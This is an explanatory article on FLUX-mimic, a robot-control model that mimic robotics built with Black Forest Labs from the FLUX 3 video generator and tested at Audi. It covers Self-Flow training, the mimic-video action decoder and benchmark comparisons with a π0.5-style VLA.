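# FLUX-mimic: the robot model built on FLUX 3 and its deployment at Audi

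## The companies, the announcement and the terms needed

FLUX-mimic is a model that controls robots. It takes in camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and outputs movements for robot arms and hands. The Zurich company mimic robotics built it with Black Forest Labs, a developer of image and video generators based in Germany and the United States, and the two companies announced it on 23 July 2026. On the same day, Black Forest Labs opened early access to FLUX 3, the image, video and sound generator at the core of FLUX-mimic (*FLUX 3*, 2026). Audi has tested and deployed robots running FLUX-mimic, according to Black Forest Labs' companion announcement, *FLUX 3 x mimic*.

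Black Forest Labs presents the project as evidence that one foundation model can serve both content creation and robot control. The company argues that a model has to get contact, weight and motion right to generate believable video, so it must have learned a good deal about how objects behave, and a robot can use the same knowledge. This claim needs to be tested separately from whether the robots work, because a robot can succeed for other reasons, such as good hands or good training data.

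Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab, Audi's partner unit in the project, speaks of both testing and deploying. mimic's co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert is more cautious. In the press statement on which Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026) is based, he says mimic wants to use the partnership to prove that the model can meet the demands of real production lines. "Deployed" therefore does not necessarily mean in routine production.

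The technical paper *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) followed in November 2026. It describes how FLUX-mimic was trained and reports its results on four car-manufacturing tasks. Four of the co-authors are from BMW and none are from Audi. Most of what an outsider can check about the model comes from this paper.

### Who supplied what

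Black Forest Labs launched publicly in August 2024 with FLUX.1, a family of image generators. Its team had earlier helped develop latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, the technique and model that made AI image generation widely available. The first two FLUX generations produce only images; FLUX 3 added video and sound. *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the company has raised more than $450 million, including a $300 million round announced in December 2025 that valued it at $3.25 billion. It had about 100 staff in October 2026.

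mimic is much smaller. It grew out of the Soft Robotics Lab at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and became a separate company in 2024. Stefan Weirich runs it, with Gravert as head of product and Elvis Nava as head of technology, according to Silicon Canals. In November 2025 it raised $16 million, which brought its total to more than $20 million. Gravert explained the company's bet in SiliconANGLE's *Mimic raises $16M to build AI models for human-like robotic hands* (2025): few industrial jobs gain anything from a full humanoid body, so mimic puts dexterous hands on ordinary robot arms. The newest of these, the Hand M1, moves its fingers by tendons and has a sense of touch. mimic unveiled it in the same week as FLUX-mimic, together with a wearable recording device, as eWeek's *Mimic Robotics Wants to Rethink Factory Automation With a Human-Like Hand* (2026) reported.

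The difference in funding partly explains the partnership. Black Forest Labs has raised roughly twenty times as much as mimic, and a company of mimic's size could hardly afford to train its own leading video generator. Black Forest Labs had no robots on factory floors, so it gave mimic early access to FLUX 3 and contributed its experience in training large models. mimic brought recordings of robots handling objects, the smaller network that turns the generator's internal signals into movements, the robot hardware and the software that runs everything on site. The clearest account of this division is Air Street Press' *FLUX 3*, whose publisher is an investor in Black Forest Labs. Audi contributed factory tasks involving flexible parts and fine manipulation, which decades of automation had left to people.

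The companies did not publish the model's price, licence or size with the announcement. They also did not say whether mimic has exclusive rights to use FLUX 3 in factories, or who owns the recordings that mimic makes at a customer's site. Ownership matters because Chisari and colleagues state that they used their entire collection of industrial recordings to train the video model. A manufacturer would want to know whether a video model trained on footage of its parts and fixtures may later serve a competitor, which neither the announcement nor the paper makes clear.

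### FLUX 3, FLUX-mimic and FLUX 3 Action

FLUX 3 generates images, or up to 20 seconds of video with matching sound, from text, pictures or existing clips. The family has since gained image-only models, including FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026 and FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). These image models do not control robots.

FLUX-mimic is the robot model that mimic and Black Forest Labs made from the video part of FLUX 3. It runs inside mimic's system of hands, cameras and control software.

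FLUX 3 Action is a robot model that Black Forest Labs released under its own name in September 2026. It also derives from FLUX 3, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and comes with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports its headline results on a simulated benchmark, whereas the FLUX-mimic results come from physical robots, so readers can infer little about one model's performance from the other's results. The size of FLUX 3 Action also does not indicate how large FLUX-mimic is.

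### How a robot learns from demonstrations

In robotics, a policy is a trained model that determines a robot's next action from what it senses. A conventional factory robot instead follows a path programmed by an engineer, which works as long as every part is in its expected position. This method does not work for a foam seal that bends differently each time.

mimic trains its policy by imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what a competent person did in the same situation. The examples come mostly from teleoperation. An operator steers the robot through the task while cameras film the scene and software logs every movement, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) describes. The operator's controls vary. The tendon-driven hand in *mimic-one*, for example, follows either a sensor glove or a virtual-reality interface. Each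 recording pairs the images at a given moment with the movement the operator chose at that moment, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements from similar images.

Such recordings are expensive because the operator, robot, parts and fixtures must all be available at once, and recording an hour of demonstrations ties them up for at least an hour. Video of a worker doing the job by hand is cheaper, but it contains no robot commands for the policy to copy. The more a model can learn from plain video, the fewer hours of teleoperation a new task requires, which explains much of the interest in FLUX-mimic.

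A policy of this kind usually predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, rather than a single command. In the November paper, a chunk holds 20 actions at a rate of 15 per second, which covers about 1.3 seconds of motion. The robot carries out the first eight, roughly half a second's worth, before it moves on to a newer chunk. Chunks let the robot keep moving while the network is computing, and they keep successive movements consistent. But the last actions it carries out from each chunk are based on slightly old camera images.

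Inside the policy, a neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The numbers in the inner layers are called features. To predict the next second of a film in which fingers close on a strip of foam, a network needs features that contain some information about where the fingers are heading and how foam gives way under pressure. Another network can read these features directly, without waiting for a finished picture.

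The backbone is the large pretrained network that supplies such features. In FLUX-mimic, it is the video model from FLUX 3. The action decoder, which Chisari and colleagues call the action expert, is the smaller network that turns these features into the action chunk.

### What the backbone learns before the first demonstration

Most recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, whose backbone was trained on still images paired with text. The backbone can pick out a cable or a bracket and relate it to an instruction such as "clip the black cable into the white clips". But still images contain no motion, so a photograph of a rubber seal in someone's hand does not show how far the seal sags when the hand lifts it, or what happens when it meets the edge of a groove.

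A video-action model, or VAM, starts from a video generator instead. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at mimic, introduced the term in *mimic-video*. They argue that robot demonstrations need only teach a VAM control, because its backbone has already trained on video of things moving. The backbone of a VLA brings knowledge of what things are, so the demonstrations have to teach it both how things move and how to control the robot. In the later conference version, they illustrate the difference with a person cutting carrots, shown once as a captioned picture and once as a captioned video.

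The contrast is useful, but it is less clear-cut in the systems people actually compare. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence and the main rival in the FLUX-mimic tests, has an image-and-text backbone. But its published version has also trained on demonstrations from many kinds of robots, so it has had plenty of exposure to motion before it starts a new factory task. FLUX-mimic's backbone trained on general web video, but also on hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, and on mimic's industrial recordings, which included film of the same tasks on which Chisari and colleagues later tested it. When FLUX-mimic beats π0.5, the difference between video and still images is one of several possible reasons.

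"Control only" is also a simplification, because control can be the hard part to learn for an unfamiliar robot hand. A video model may learn that a clip snaps shut when pressed, but it can't learn from video how mimic's finger joints must turn to apply that pressure.

Black Forest Labs uses a related term, world action model (WAM), for models that predict future actions jointly with future video, and applies it to FLUX 3 Action. The boundary between WAMs and VAMs is loose. Black Forest Labs' comparison of robot models lists DreamZero, a model from early 2026, as a WAM, while Chisari and colleagues list it as a VAM. FLUX-mimic is also close to the boundary. In the November version, it is trained to predict both video and actions, but it does not generate the full video when controlling a robot. For any such model, it matters in practice whether it has to generate the video while the robot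 waits, because that takes computing time.

### Flow matching

The backbone and the action decoder of FLUX-mimic both learn by flow matching, a method for training a network to turn random noise into realistic data. *Out of the Black Forest* notes that Black Forest Labs had used the method since its first image models. It works with any data that can be expressed as numbers. The backbone learns to produce compressed video, and the action decoder learns to produce chunks of robot commands, rescaled to a standard range.

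Training begins by spoiling a good example. Take one clean number *x* from the data and one random number *ε*, the noise, and mix them in a proportion set by *t*, which runs from 0 for clean data to 1 for pure noise:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

The direction from the data to the noise is the target velocity:

u = ε − x

The network receives the mixture xₜ and the value of *t*, and predicts *u*. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's prediction and the true *u* over many examples.

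Suppose the clean value is 0.2, the noise is 1.0 and *t* is 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, and the target velocity is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A network that correctly predicts this velocity can recover the clean value. The mixture is halfway along the path, so subtracting half the velocity gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

The network usually cannot be that certain. A clean value of 0.4 and a noise value of 0.8 also mix to 0.6, but with a target velocity of only 0.4. If both cases are equally common, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.6. One jump at that velocity ends at 0.3, which is neither clean value. In a picture, such averages look like blur. In a robot, they can be worse. If one demonstration passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle.

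Flow-matching models deal with this in two ways. First, they move towards clean data in several short steps, called denoising steps, and run the network again at each one. Early steps can then settle on one of the possible results, which later steps refine. Second, they give the network other inputs besides the noisy number. The video backbone receives the instruction and the preceding camera frames, and the action decoder receives the robot's position and the backbone's features, which narrow down the movements that make sense.

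FLUX-mimic runs its backbone for only one denoising step before the action decoder takes over. One step is too few to produce a good video, but the decoder needs only the backbone's features. Its performance therefore depends on how informative those features are, and ordinary flow matching trains them only indirectly, through the quality of the final prediction. To address this, Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 with Self-Flow, its own extension of flow matching, which adds a training target for the features themselves.

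## Training a video model whose features a robot can use

FLUX-mimic needs a backbone that predicts video well and has features a small action decoder can read. A model can predict well without having readable features. Suppose a robot has to detect whether its fingers have closed on a rubber seal. One video model might have a feature that is positive when they have closed and negative when they haven't, so a decoder can read the answer from one number. Another model might spread the same information over two features, which have the same sign when the fingers have closed and opposite signs when they haven't. This model may predict the next frame just as well, because its later layers can combine the two features. But no weighted sum of them separates the two cases, so the decoder would need extra layers, and probably more demonstrations to train them.

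Black Forest Labs argues more generally that if a model's features don't separate causes from effects, decoding them is as hard as decoding the raw input.

Ordinary flow matching does little to prevent such tangles. A generator handles an image, a clip or a sound as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that describes a small patch of the picture or a short stretch of sound. Flow matching normally mixes the same proportion of noise into every token. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), who introduced Self-Flow in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, argue that a network can often remove the noise from a token using only the neighbouring tokens. For example, a noisy patch in the middle of a grey door probably looks like the patches around it. In video, the network can also copy much of one frame from another without modelling what the objects are doing.

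### Borrowing features from another network

Before Self-Flow, the most successful remedy was to use features from an encoder, a network that turns an image into features but generates nothing. REPA, the standard method, usually uses DINOv2, an encoder that learned to give similar features to images with similar content. During training, REPA adjusts the generator to bring its inner features closer to the encoder's features for the same image. An encoder with only 86 million parameters can greatly improve a generator this way. Chefer and colleagues take that as a sign that generators do not learn strong features on their own.

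A more capable borrowed encoder can also give worse results. Larger and newer versions of DINO made the generated images worse. DINOv2-B, the smallest and weakest version, gave the best images, and DINOv3-H+, the most capable, gave the worst. V-JEPA 2, an encoder made for video, and Depth Anything 3, which estimates the distance of objects from the camera, both gave worse video than using no encoder. A developer therefore can't assume that the most capable encoder will work best, and a model that generates images, video and sound together would need one that suits all three.

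### Self-Flow step by step

Self-Flow replaces the outside encoder with a slowly changing copy of the generator itself. The network in training is the student and the copy is the teacher. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a clean example, such as a video clip, and draw two random noise levels, *t* and *s*, from the same distribution.
2. Choose a random subset of the tokens, the mask *M*. Give the tokens in *M* noise level *s* and all others noise level *t*.
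3. Feed this unevenly noisy version to the student, along with the noise level of each token. The student predicts the velocity for every token, as in ordinary flow matching.
4. Make another version of the same clip in which every token has the lower of the two noise levels, and feed it to the teacher.
5. Adjust the student so that its velocity predictions improve and its features come closer to the teacher's.

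In symbols, token *i* has its own noise level τᵢ, and the student receives

xᵢ(τᵢ) = (1 − τᵢ) · xᵢ + τᵢ · εᵢ, where τᵢ = s if *i* is in *M*, and τᵢ = t otherwise.

If *t* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3, the student receives some tokens at a noise level of 0.3 and the rest at 0.8, while the teacher receives the whole clip at 0.3. To match the teacher's features for a very noisy token, the student has to learn to use clearer tokens elsewhere in the clip. For example, a clear patch showing a fingertip pressing into foam helps the student work out the dent that noise hides in another patch.

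The mask covers 25% of the tokens for images, 50% for sound and only 10% for video, where successive frames repeat much of the same content. Both noise levels come from the same distribution, so the masked tokens are cleaner than the rest about half the time.

Using two noise levels is a compromise. Chefer and colleagues also tried hiding some tokens completely and giving every token its own noise level, but both methods made the generated images much worse. A finished generator always works on input with the same noise level throughout, and these methods rarely train the network on such input.

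The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's and are not trained separately. After each step, they become 0.9999 times their old value plus 0.0001 times the student's current weights. The average reflects roughly the last 10,000 steps, so the student's target changes slowly. The teacher adds compute to each training step but none to running the finished model.

The feature-prediction loss measures how well the two sets of features line up:

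L_rep = −cos( h(student features at layer *l*), teacher features at layer *k* )

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The function *h* is a small additional network that transforms the student's features before the comparison. Layer *l* is 30% of the way through the network and layer *k* is 70%, so the student's early layers learn to predict features the teacher computes in later layers. Features from shallow teacher layers give the student too little to learn from, and applying the loss to deep student layers interferes with generation.

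The complete objective adds this to the usual flow-matching loss, L_gen:

L = L_gen + γ · L_rep

The weight γ was 0.8 in the experiments. Both the feature loss and the uneven noise improved image quality on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Removing the feature loss worsened the image error score by more than 4 points, and removing the mask while keeping the feature loss worsened it by more than 1 point.

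### Results for images, video and sound

Chefer and colleagues trained separate generators, each with about 625 million parameters, on 20 million images, 6 million videos and about a million ten-second music clips. They scored each generator with a Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated samples with those of real ones. Lower scores are better, but scores for images, video and sound can't be compared with one another.

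| Training method | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 4.08 | 50.95 | 148.87 |
| REPA, best result with a borrowed encoder | 3.92 | 49.59 | 148.88 |
| SRA, no outside encoder | 3.70 | 49.75 | 147.22 |
| Self-Flow | 3.61 | 47.81 | 145.65 |

Compared with plain flow matching, Self-Flow cut the error by about 12% for images, 6% for video and 2% for sound. SRA, an earlier method, also trains a generator to match features from an averaged copy of itself, but without the mask and the two noise levels. It achieves about four-fifths of Self-Flow's improvement on images, but less than two-fifths on video. Self-Flow's additions therefore seem to help most with video, which a robot backbone depends on.

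Chefer and colleagues also trained single networks on images, video and sound together, using five weightings of the three. Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on every measure in all five, by 0.2% to 9.6%. In another test, models predicted a video with matching sound from a starting image. Models first trained on all three kinds of data made better videos than models first trained on video alone, which supports Black Forest Labs' decision to train FLUX 3 on all its kinds of data at once. But a Self-Flow model trained only on video still beat a plain flow-matching model trained on all three, so in this test the training method mattered more than the extra kinds of data.

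These scores all measure output quality. The most direct evidence of how readable the features are comes from a linear probe, which uses a single layer of weighted sums to identify the object in a photograph from the generator's features. The probe was clearly more accurate with features from the early and middle layers of the Self-Flow model than with those from plain flow matching. The rubber seal example calls for this kind of simple reading, but identifying objects in photographs is a very different task from judging whether a grip is about to slip.

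### The simulated robot test

The same researchers then turned two of their jointly trained models into robot policies, one trained with Self-Flow and the other with plain flow matching. They added input and output layers for actions and trained both on 73,500 episodes from RT-1, a collection of recorded robot demonstrations. Each model predicted 49 video frames and six actions at a time. SIMPLER, a robot simulator, carried out all six actions and returned a new image, and the model predicted again.

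Training lasted 100,000 steps, with a test every 10,000 on four groups of tasks: picking up a Coke can, opening or closing a drawer, moving one object near another, and opening a drawer to put something inside. After 30,000 steps, the Self-Flow model was ahead in every group, and the plain model had never managed to open a drawer and put an object inside. By the end, the two were about equal on the can and simple drawer tasks, but Self-Flow kept a clear lead on the two harder groups. The exact size of that lead is uncertain because those groups had the fewest attempts. Each round of testing included ten attempts at moving one object near another and seven at the drawer-and-place tasks, with two rounds per checkpoint.

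Black Forest Labs summarises the result as equal success in half the training steps, and concludes that a robot needs less data to reach the same capability. But both models trained on the same 73,500 episodes. A model that needs half the steps makes fewer passes through those recordings, which saves computing time but does not show that half as many demonstrations would have been enough. To test that, the researchers would have had to train and compare both models on smaller sets of recordings.

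Another difference is that Chefer and colleagues retrained the entire network to produce actions alongside video, whereas FLUX-mimic has a separate decoder that reads the backbone's features. Their result is good evidence that Self-Flow gives robot training a better starting point, but weaker evidence that it makes the features easier for a small decoder to read, because retraining the entire network can itself make the features easier to use.

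### From the experiments to FLUX 3

Black Forest Labs describes FLUX 3 as the scaled-up version of Self-Flow. The measured comparisons with plain flow matching all come from models with fewer than 700 million parameters, and the video models trained on low-resolution clips of 45 frames. An intermediate model with 4 billion parameters trained on 200 million images, 6 million videos and 2 million pairs of video and sound, according to VentureBeat. The Self-Flow paper presents sample images and videos from this model but no error scores. When Black Forest Labs launched FLUX 3, it illustrated the benefits of Self-Flow with the earlier research's results on generation error and robot success in simulation. Any estimate of how much Self-Flow contributes at FLUX 3's scale is therefore an extrapolation. The trend is encouraging, though, because Self-Flow's lead over REPA in image tests grew as the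 models grew from 290 million to 1 billion parameters.

FLUX 3 trained on images, video and sound together from the start. Video prediction used more than 95% of the total compute, according to Black Forest Labs. Sound requires much less, making up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video with audio. The company expects robot actions to behave much like sound, because they too consist of few numbers and are closely tied to what the cameras show. It later tested this by adding actions to FLUX 3's training.

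The published figures for the amount of training video differ. Black Forest Labs reports tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours focused on people and robots handling objects. Chisari and colleagues report millions of hours in total, including hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation. The figures may refer to different versions of the model, since mimic began with an early version of FLUX 3, but neither company explains the difference.

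The gap affects how one interprets the results. For example, 300,000 hours of manipulation footage would be 1% of a 30-million-hour collection but 10% of a 3-million-hour one. A high share would suggest that this footage accounts for much of FLUX-mimic's skill, and that a rival with a good general video model would still have to collect a lot of it. Neither company has reported a test of the backbone without this footage, or without mimic's own factory recordings.

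FLUX 3 is a competitive video generator. In Black Forest Labs' preliminary comparisons of ten-second clips, it won 93% of match-ups against Luma Ray 3.2, 77% against Runway Gen-4.5, and 52% against Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash. These preference scores depend on how a clip looks and sounds, but they don't measure whether a foam part bends by the right amount, which would be more useful to a robot builder.

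Anyone who wanted to reproduce the backbone would also lack several basic facts, including its size. Black Forest Labs describes the backbone as the largest component of FLUX-mimic, but neither the announcement nor the November paper gives a figure. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives 5.6 billion parameters for the image model of that name, but neither that number nor the size of FLUX 3 Action is a reliable guide, because the company can build models of different sizes from the same research. The company also argues that better features allow a smaller and faster backbone, so FLUX-mimic's may be smaller than either model.

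The total computing budget and the settings FLUX 3 used for Self-Flow are also missing. Chisari and colleagues give the combined objective but not the weight on the feature loss or the share of tokens in the mask. The companies have not said how much of the manipulation footage shows people and how much shows robots, where the general video came from, or on what terms they obtained it.

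## Getting robot actions out of a video model

A trained video model can generate video of a hand laying a seal in a groove, but a robot needs commands for its joints. FLUX-mimic gets these commands with a method from mimic-video, an earlier model that Pai and colleagues published in December 2025 and presented in revised form at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026.

### Ways to use a predicted future

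The most direct approach is to generate a video of the robot doing the task, then work out which movements would produce what the video shows. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives UniPi, a 2023 system, as an early example. UniPi's video generator produces the future frames, and a separate network compares neighbouring frames to infer the action between them. Inferring an action from the change it causes is called inverse dynamics, while predicting the change from the action is called forward dynamics.

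Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that the generator can learn from plain video, and only the inverse dynamics network needs recordings with robot actions. An engineer can also watch the generated video to see what the robot is about to attempt. But the robot has to wait for a complete video before each action chunk, and a mistake in the video, such as a finger passing through a part, can carry over into the robot's movements.

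Another approach is to generate video and actions together in one network. UWM, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes, gives video and actions separate noise levels so that it can do several tasks. It generates actions almost as if there were no video when the video is held at pure noise. It infers the actions that connect the frames when given clean video, and predicts the video that would follow when given clean actions. Training on both helps the movements agree with the predicted video. But adapting the network to produce actions requires robot recordings, and the goals of realistic pictures and precise movements can conflict.

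The mimic-video approach stops generation partway through and feeds the backbone's features to an action decoder. This avoids most of the computation and still lets the backbone learn from video without action data. VPP, an earlier policy, also used a video model's features. But such features are hard to inspect, as Zhang and colleagues note. A policy may succeed because it uses information about the future or because it has learned shortcuts from the current image, and its success rate does not show which.

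### The backbone and the decoder

mimic-video's backbone is Cosmos-Predict2, an open video generator from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 2 billion parameters. It receives the instruction, five recent frames and random noise in place of the next 56 frames. At five frames per second, those 56 frames cover about 11 seconds. Pai and colleagues found that five past frames worked better than one, probably because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving.

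The action decoder has 500 million parameters and produces three seconds of commands, or 45 commands at 15 per second on the physical robots. It starts from a noisy action chunk and the robot's current position. Each layer draws information from the video features, relates the actions in the chunk to one another and then transforms the result.

The decoder takes all its video features from the backbone's 19th layer. Success fell sharply when it read from layers near the beginning or end. Anyone applying the method to another backbone would have to find the best layer for that backbone.

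The decoder acts as an inverse dynamics model. Suppose a robot can put a part in either of two empty slots. An ordinary policy has to choose a slot and work out how to reach it. If the video features already represent the part going into the left slot, the decoder only has to find the joint movements that put it there. Pai and colleagues argue that this is a much simpler problem, usually with one right answer, so a small decoder can learn it from few demonstrations.

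### Training in two stages

The backbone first continues its video training on robot recordings, without the recorded actions. This teaches it what the robot, cameras and tasks look like. mimic-video uses LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the backbone keeps most of what it learned from general video. For the tests on physical robots, this stage used 200 hours of recordings.

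The second stage freezes the backbone and trains the decoder from scratch. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a recorded demonstration, with its past frames, the frames that actually followed, the robot's position *q*, the instruction *l* and the action chunk *A*.
2. Draw two independent noise levels, τᵥ for the video and τₐ for the actions. As before, 0 means clean data and 1 means pure noise.
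3. Mix noise into the future frames at level τᵥ and into the actions at level τₐ.
4. Run the backbone on the clean past frames and noisy future frames, and keep the features *h* from layer 19.
5. Have the decoder predict the velocity of the noisy actions, and adjust it to reduce the error.

The loss is ordinary flow matching for the actions, with the video features as an extra input:

L = ‖ π(A(τₐ), q, h, τₐ, τᵥ) − (εₐ − A) ‖²

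Here π is the decoder's prediction, A(τₐ) is the noisy action chunk and εₐ is the noise mixed into it. Training also hides the robot's position in a fifth of the examples, because the decoder could otherwise memorise which movement usually follows a given position and rely too little on the video.

The two noise levels are independent, so the decoder learns to use features from every stage of video generation. After training, an engineer can choose how far to denoise the video and can use a different setting for each task.

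Freezing the backbone keeps training on the decoder's small set of demonstrations from disturbing it, but also prevents it from adapting its features to the robot. *DeVA* (2026) reports that a similar policy succeeded in 49.6% of attempts on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, when its backbone trained along with the action network, but only 22.4% when the backbone was frozen. That policy read features from the final denoising step, where mimic-video's features are also poor, so freezing may do less harm at higher noise levels. The version of FLUX-mimic that Chisari and colleagues describe no longer freezes the backbone during policy training.

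### Generating an action chunk

When the robot is working, there is no recording of the future to add noise to. The system starts from pure noise and generates an action chunk in four steps:

1. Draw random noise for the future video, z(1), and for the action chunk, A(1).
2. Denoise the video from level 1 down to the chosen level τᵥ:

   z(τᵥ) = z(1) + ∫₁^τᵥ v(z_past, z(τ), l, τ) dτ

3. Run the first 19 layers of the backbone on the partly denoised video and keep the features:

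   h = v₁₉(z_past, z(τᵥ), l, τᵥ)

4. Denoise the actions completely, using the same video features throughout:

   A(0) = A(1) + ∫₁⁰ π(A(τ), q, h, τ, τᵥ) dτ

The robot then carries out A(0). Here *v* is the velocity the backbone predicts for the video, v₁₉ denotes the backbone's features at layer 19, and z_past is the recent video. A computer approximates each integral with a series of short steps. Since noise decreases with each step, the step subtracts a small part of the predicted velocity, as in the earlier example with single numbers.

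Step 2 takes the most compute, because every denoising step requires a pass through the whole backbone. If τᵥ is 1, the video stays at pure noise and step 2 is skipped. The backbone then runs only once, up to layer 19. The decoder still takes several steps to denoise the actions, but it is four times smaller than the backbone and processes far less data.

### Control when the future is known

Pai and colleagues tested whether the difficulty lies in predicting the future or in turning a prediction into movement. In an "oracle" experiment, they compared how well the decoder performed with features from real video of an expert completing the task and with features from the backbone's own predictions.

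Control was nearly perfect with the real future video, both for the original Cosmos-Predict2 and for the version adapted to robot video. Success was lower with predicted video, though adapting the backbone helped. The features therefore contain enough information to recover the movements in these tasks, and most of the remaining failures come from poor predictions.

Pai and colleagues go further and conclude that a policy's performance scales directly with the quality of its video model, but the experiment doesn't establish that. It compares two versions of one backbone with a perfect future, so it doesn't show how much a robot would gain from a moderately better generator. A generator can also improve in ways that don't matter to a robot, such as more realistic lighting.

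The real video also reveals much of the correct action, because it shows the robot's own arm moving to the right place, and a robot at work has no video of its own future movements. A camera may not show everything a task requires, either. For example, two attempts to press a clip into place can look almost the same until one fails for lack of force. The experiment also didn't give the same future frames to a different kind of encoder, so it can't show that a video generator's features are especially good for recovering actions.

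### Why the noisiest video worked best

Pai and colleagues varied τᵥ on four SIMPLER tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting a spoon on a towel, stacking blocks and moving an aubergine. When all four tasks shared one setting, pure noise gave the highest average success rate, 46.9%, even though it gave the decoder the least clear view of the future.

Pure noise is a good default, but the best setting differed between tasks. Choosing τᵥ separately for each task raised the average to 56.3%, with better results on the carrot, spoon and block tasks. That figure is probably optimistic for new work, because the researchers compared noise levels on the same tasks they used to calculate it.

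The backbone can produce useful features even when the future video is pure noise (τᵥ = 1), because it still receives clean past frames and the instruction. Its target is the noise minus the clean future video. Since it receives the noise directly, it has to estimate the future video to predict the difference. Its features can therefore contain a rough forecast before any denoising.

Pai and colleagues give two reasons why further denoising can make results worse. First, the decoder trains on features from real future video with noise added, but in use it receives features from generated video, which contains errors absent from its training data. Leaving the video noisy hides many of those errors. Second, when the video is almost clean, the backbone has little noise left to remove, so its layers can pass the video along nearly unchanged without representing how the scene will develop.

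To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the decoder real future video with different amounts of noise, which removed generation errors. The decoder reproduced the recorded actions most accurately at τᵥ ≈ 0.4, and its error rose sharply as the noise approached zero. Clean video is therefore a poor source of features even when it is correct. The result also suggests that a backbone with more accurate predictions might work better with some denoising, which would give up some of the speed gain.

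### When one pass is enough

With only one pass, flow matching again produces an average of the possible futures. In the example with two empty slots, the predicted future shows the part partly in each. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the general case and argues that one pass therefore doesn't select a particular future. The decoder then has to choose the slot. It can, because it also generates actions by flow matching, but this is harder than inverse dynamics alone.

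Later experiments give conflicting evidence on how much this matters. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) took a model that normally denoises video in ten steps and stopped it early. On a group of simulated tasks, one pass over pure noise gave almost all the benefit. It beat a model without the future frames by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test, and the other nine passes never added more than 1.8 points. The noise also had to resemble what the backbone was given in its video training. Replacing it with zeros cut average success from 94.2% to 54.9%.

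*Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (Mishra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result with a design very close to mimic-video. The model uses a newer Cosmos backbone of the same size and reads features from its 20th layer. It worked best at a noise level of 0.883, which takes three passes. On a physical two-armed robot trained on 24 tasks, features from pure noise failed on every test task, while features at 0.883 had an average success rate of 71.7%.

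Kapoor and colleagues found that how well one pass from pure noise worked depended on the data. It matched full video generation on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark with modest changes to familiar scenes. After training on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings from 564 real scenes, the same approach succeeded in less than 3% of simulated attempts, compared with 96.7% with a fully generated future. This isn't an exact test of mimic-video, because they trained their decoder only on features from pure noise, while mimic-video also trains its decoder on partly visible futures.

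The proposed explanation is that LIBERO leaves fewer plausible futures than DROID. Videos generated from random noise differed from the demonstrations more than ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO. If this is right, a single pass is a reasonable choice for a factory station, where the same part arrives at the same fixture with the same instruction. It would be riskier for a robot that must handle many tasks in unfamiliar places.

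A developer who needs both speed and variety can change the training. Zhou and colleagues set half of their training examples to pure noise, the only noise level the robot uses when it runs, and raised average success from 90.8% to 94.2%. Kapoor and colleagues instead retrained the backbone so that one pass from a given noise sample produces one particular future, which brought success on the DROID tasks to 93.3%.

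Developers can also check whether a decoder uses the predicted future. Mishra and colleagues compared how much their action network relied on predicted frames and on the current frame. In successful attempts, the network relied more on the predicted frames, especially while the robot was choosing an object or destination. The balance shifted towards the current frame during grasping and placing, and also when the features were noisier. The shift caused by noise may be harmless for a precise insertion but harmful when the robot has to choose between parts.

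*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to corrupt the predicted future or reverse its order, keep everything else fixed and see whether the actions change. The oracle experiment shows that mimic-video's decoder responds to a future that is visible in its input, but Pai and colleagues did not run an equivalent check at pure noise, the setting they recommend.

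### Results against a comparable VLA

Pai and colleagues built their own VLA, modelled on π0.5, to test whether video is a better starting point than images and text. The VLA combines PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter image-and-text backbone, with the same decoder design as mimic-video. They also searched for the VLA's best layer and trained both models on the same robot data. For the physical robots, they retrained the whole VLA because that worked better than keeping the backbone and decoder separate.

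| Test | mimic-video | Comparable VLA |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, average of four tasks | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| LIBERO, average of three task groups | 93.9% | 85.9% |
| Physical robot: tape measure into box | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Physical robot: package handover | 92.6% | 60.7% |

The SIMPLER result is the weakest of the four. Both models' scores are consistent with 24 attempts per task, which would mean mimic-video succeeded in 45 of 96 attempts and the VLA in 34. Luck could explain part of that gap. Eight of the 11 extra successes came from the aubergine task, and the VLA was better at stacking blocks.

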